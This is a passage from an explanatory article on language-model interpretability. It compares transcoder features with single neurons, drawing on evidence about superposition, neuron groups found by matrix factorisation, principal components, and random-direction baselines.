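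That conclusion is weaker for the largest dictionary, where only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring features were neuron features. It also depends on the training method. These transcoders keep a fixed number of features active on each token. Another common method, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold. With JumpReLU, 67,000 features recurred in a dictionary of 262,000, but only 13,000 features matched neurons, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which are the best candidates in the study for features in superposition.

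Features may also differ between runs because of poor training. In the transcoders with a fixed number of active features, the features that matched no neuron stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Two runs would then learn different features even if the layer contained more features to find. When Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started the reading directions at those of neurons, the share that ended up aligned with a neuron (a similarity above 0.5) rose from 11 to 92 percent. Reconstruction changed little, so accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't determine which features a transcoder learns.

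Another test compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate, with the layer's own. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3. The transcoder's neuron features alone scored the same, while its other features scored about 0.05. This is evidence against the other features, although the comparison favours neurons because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron.

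### Matching predictions and reconstructing outputs

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with the neurons themselves as replacements for MLP layers. They kept only the strongest pole activations on each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer, and multiplied the resulting output by a trained matrix. They then measured how far the altered model's predictions were from the original's (KL divergence) and how poorly the replacement reconstructed the layer's output (fraction of variance unexplained).

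The pruned neurons did worse than transcoders at both reconstruction and matching the original model's predictions when used without the trained matrix. With the matrix, they matched the predictions better than transcoders did, but their reconstruction was still worse. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use all of the variance, and much of what transcoders reconstruct may go unused.

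However, the comparison is not quite even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the matrix partly to reduce the KL divergence, while transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the output. A fairer test would give the transcoders' outputs a similar trained correction. The current result shows that a few strong neurons carry most of the information the model needs, but not that they carry more of it than transcoder features could.

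### Word pairs, weak activations and the colour red

Transcoders are better than neurons at representing rare, specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of several models. For each pair, they chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it, then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated each one. In Gemma 3 4B, the pair appeared in 75.6 percent of cases for transcoder features and in none for neurons.

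The advantage over neurons depends on the transcoder. In Qwen3 4B, one type matched 21.7 percent of pairs and another only 2.6 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for neurons. The match rate also depends on the model's design. Expert neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched 20.1 percent, perhaps because the model has many more neurons. The router's sorting of tokens could also contribute, as inneratom-ai found it did for selectivity in two other models.

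On 113 broader tasks, such as detecting sentiment or programming languages, single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder features in every model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons did better on 79 tasks and worse on 15. Yet a unit can score well on such tests without representing the concept. A neuron that responds to government benefits might separate "social security" from the other examples in a test and still fire most strongly on "unemployment insurance".

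In one test, a judge model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further passage belonged to. The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when all the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the full range of activations.

One case of what packing might look like comes from Gemma 3 4B translating the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, and none was dedicated to red. The transcoder had cleaner features for red, each combining two to four neurons. On the tokens where such a feature was active, each contributing neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from those for its unrelated uses. One would expect this if a concept has no neuron of its own and later layers identify it from a combination of neurons.

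Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents all the extra features that transcoders find. Their results suggest that strong activations in late layers can mostly be read one neuron at a time. The case for superposition is stronger for rare features, weak activations and early layers.

### Groups of neurons and principal components

If some concepts need several neurons, an analyst can search for the groups directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation:

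$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

Each column of A holds a layer's activations on one token. Each column of Z is a weighted group of neurons, and Y gives how strongly each group is active on each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so a group can be added to a token's activations or left out, but it can't be subtracted. The method also favours groups with few neurons.

In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups steered the model's output better than sparse autoencoder features. They also outperformed a strong baseline, the difference between average activations on examples labelled as with and without a concept. Both comparisons are with other directions, not single neurons, so they don't show that groups are better units than neurons.

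Shafran and colleagues also found that related features reuse the same combinations of neurons. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 fire on every month, neuron 3 only on March and neuron 4 only on April, then the group for March is {1, 2, 3} and the group for April is {1, 2, 4}. Neurons 1 and 2 belong to both groups, but each has a single function, so this overlap is composition. Overlap would be evidence of packing only if the features sharing neurons were unrelated.

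Principal components are another alternative. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared them with neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network than the most important neurons, and user study participants found them significantly easier to interpret.

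Part of this result is guaranteed, because the top r principal components always explain at least as much variance as any r neurons. The user study is more informative, and it favours components that spread over many neurons, at least in AlexNet. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata's results suggest that neurons in early image models were unusually hard to interpret for reasons that later architectures removed. Principal components also don't help find superposition, because they are orthogonal and can't outnumber the neurons.

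### Random directions as a baseline

A determined reader can often find something in common among the passages that score highest along almost any direction in a layer's activations. A claim that neurons are good units therefore needs a comparison with other directions. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons compute. For such a baseline, the analyst draws a random direction, calculates every token's value along it, and applies the same description and ablation tests as for a neuron.

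Suppose 10,000 independent neurons each fire with strength 1 on 1 percent of tokens, so about 100 are active on any token. A random direction gives each neuron a weight of about 0.01 or −0.01. A token's value along that direction is the sum of the active neurons' weights, typically about 0.1 in size. Over many tokens, these sums follow a bell curve, and the highest ones come from chance combinations of unrelated neurons. If descriptions of neurons predict activations no better than descriptions of random directions do, the neurons have no special status.

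Pruning needs the same check. After a random rotation that makes every activation coordinate normally distributed, the largest 7.8 percent of coordinates by magnitude still hold about 38 percent of the squared norm. Keeping 7.8 percent of the neurons is impressive only to the extent that it beats keeping the same share of the rotated coordinates.

Neurons could do better in some of these comparisons even without training, because a gated activation is the product of two numbers. The product of two independent bell-curve variables has a kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are, of 9, compared with 3 for a single bell-curve variable. It's therefore worth running the comparisons on an untrained model as well.

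Random directions are also an easy baseline because they mix thousands of neurons, while the transcoder features for red mixed two to four. A stricter test would compare single neurons with random mixtures of two to four neurons that match them in variance and firing rate. If the mixtures were as easy to describe, the single neuron would not be the natural unit, even if both were far easier to describe than random directions.
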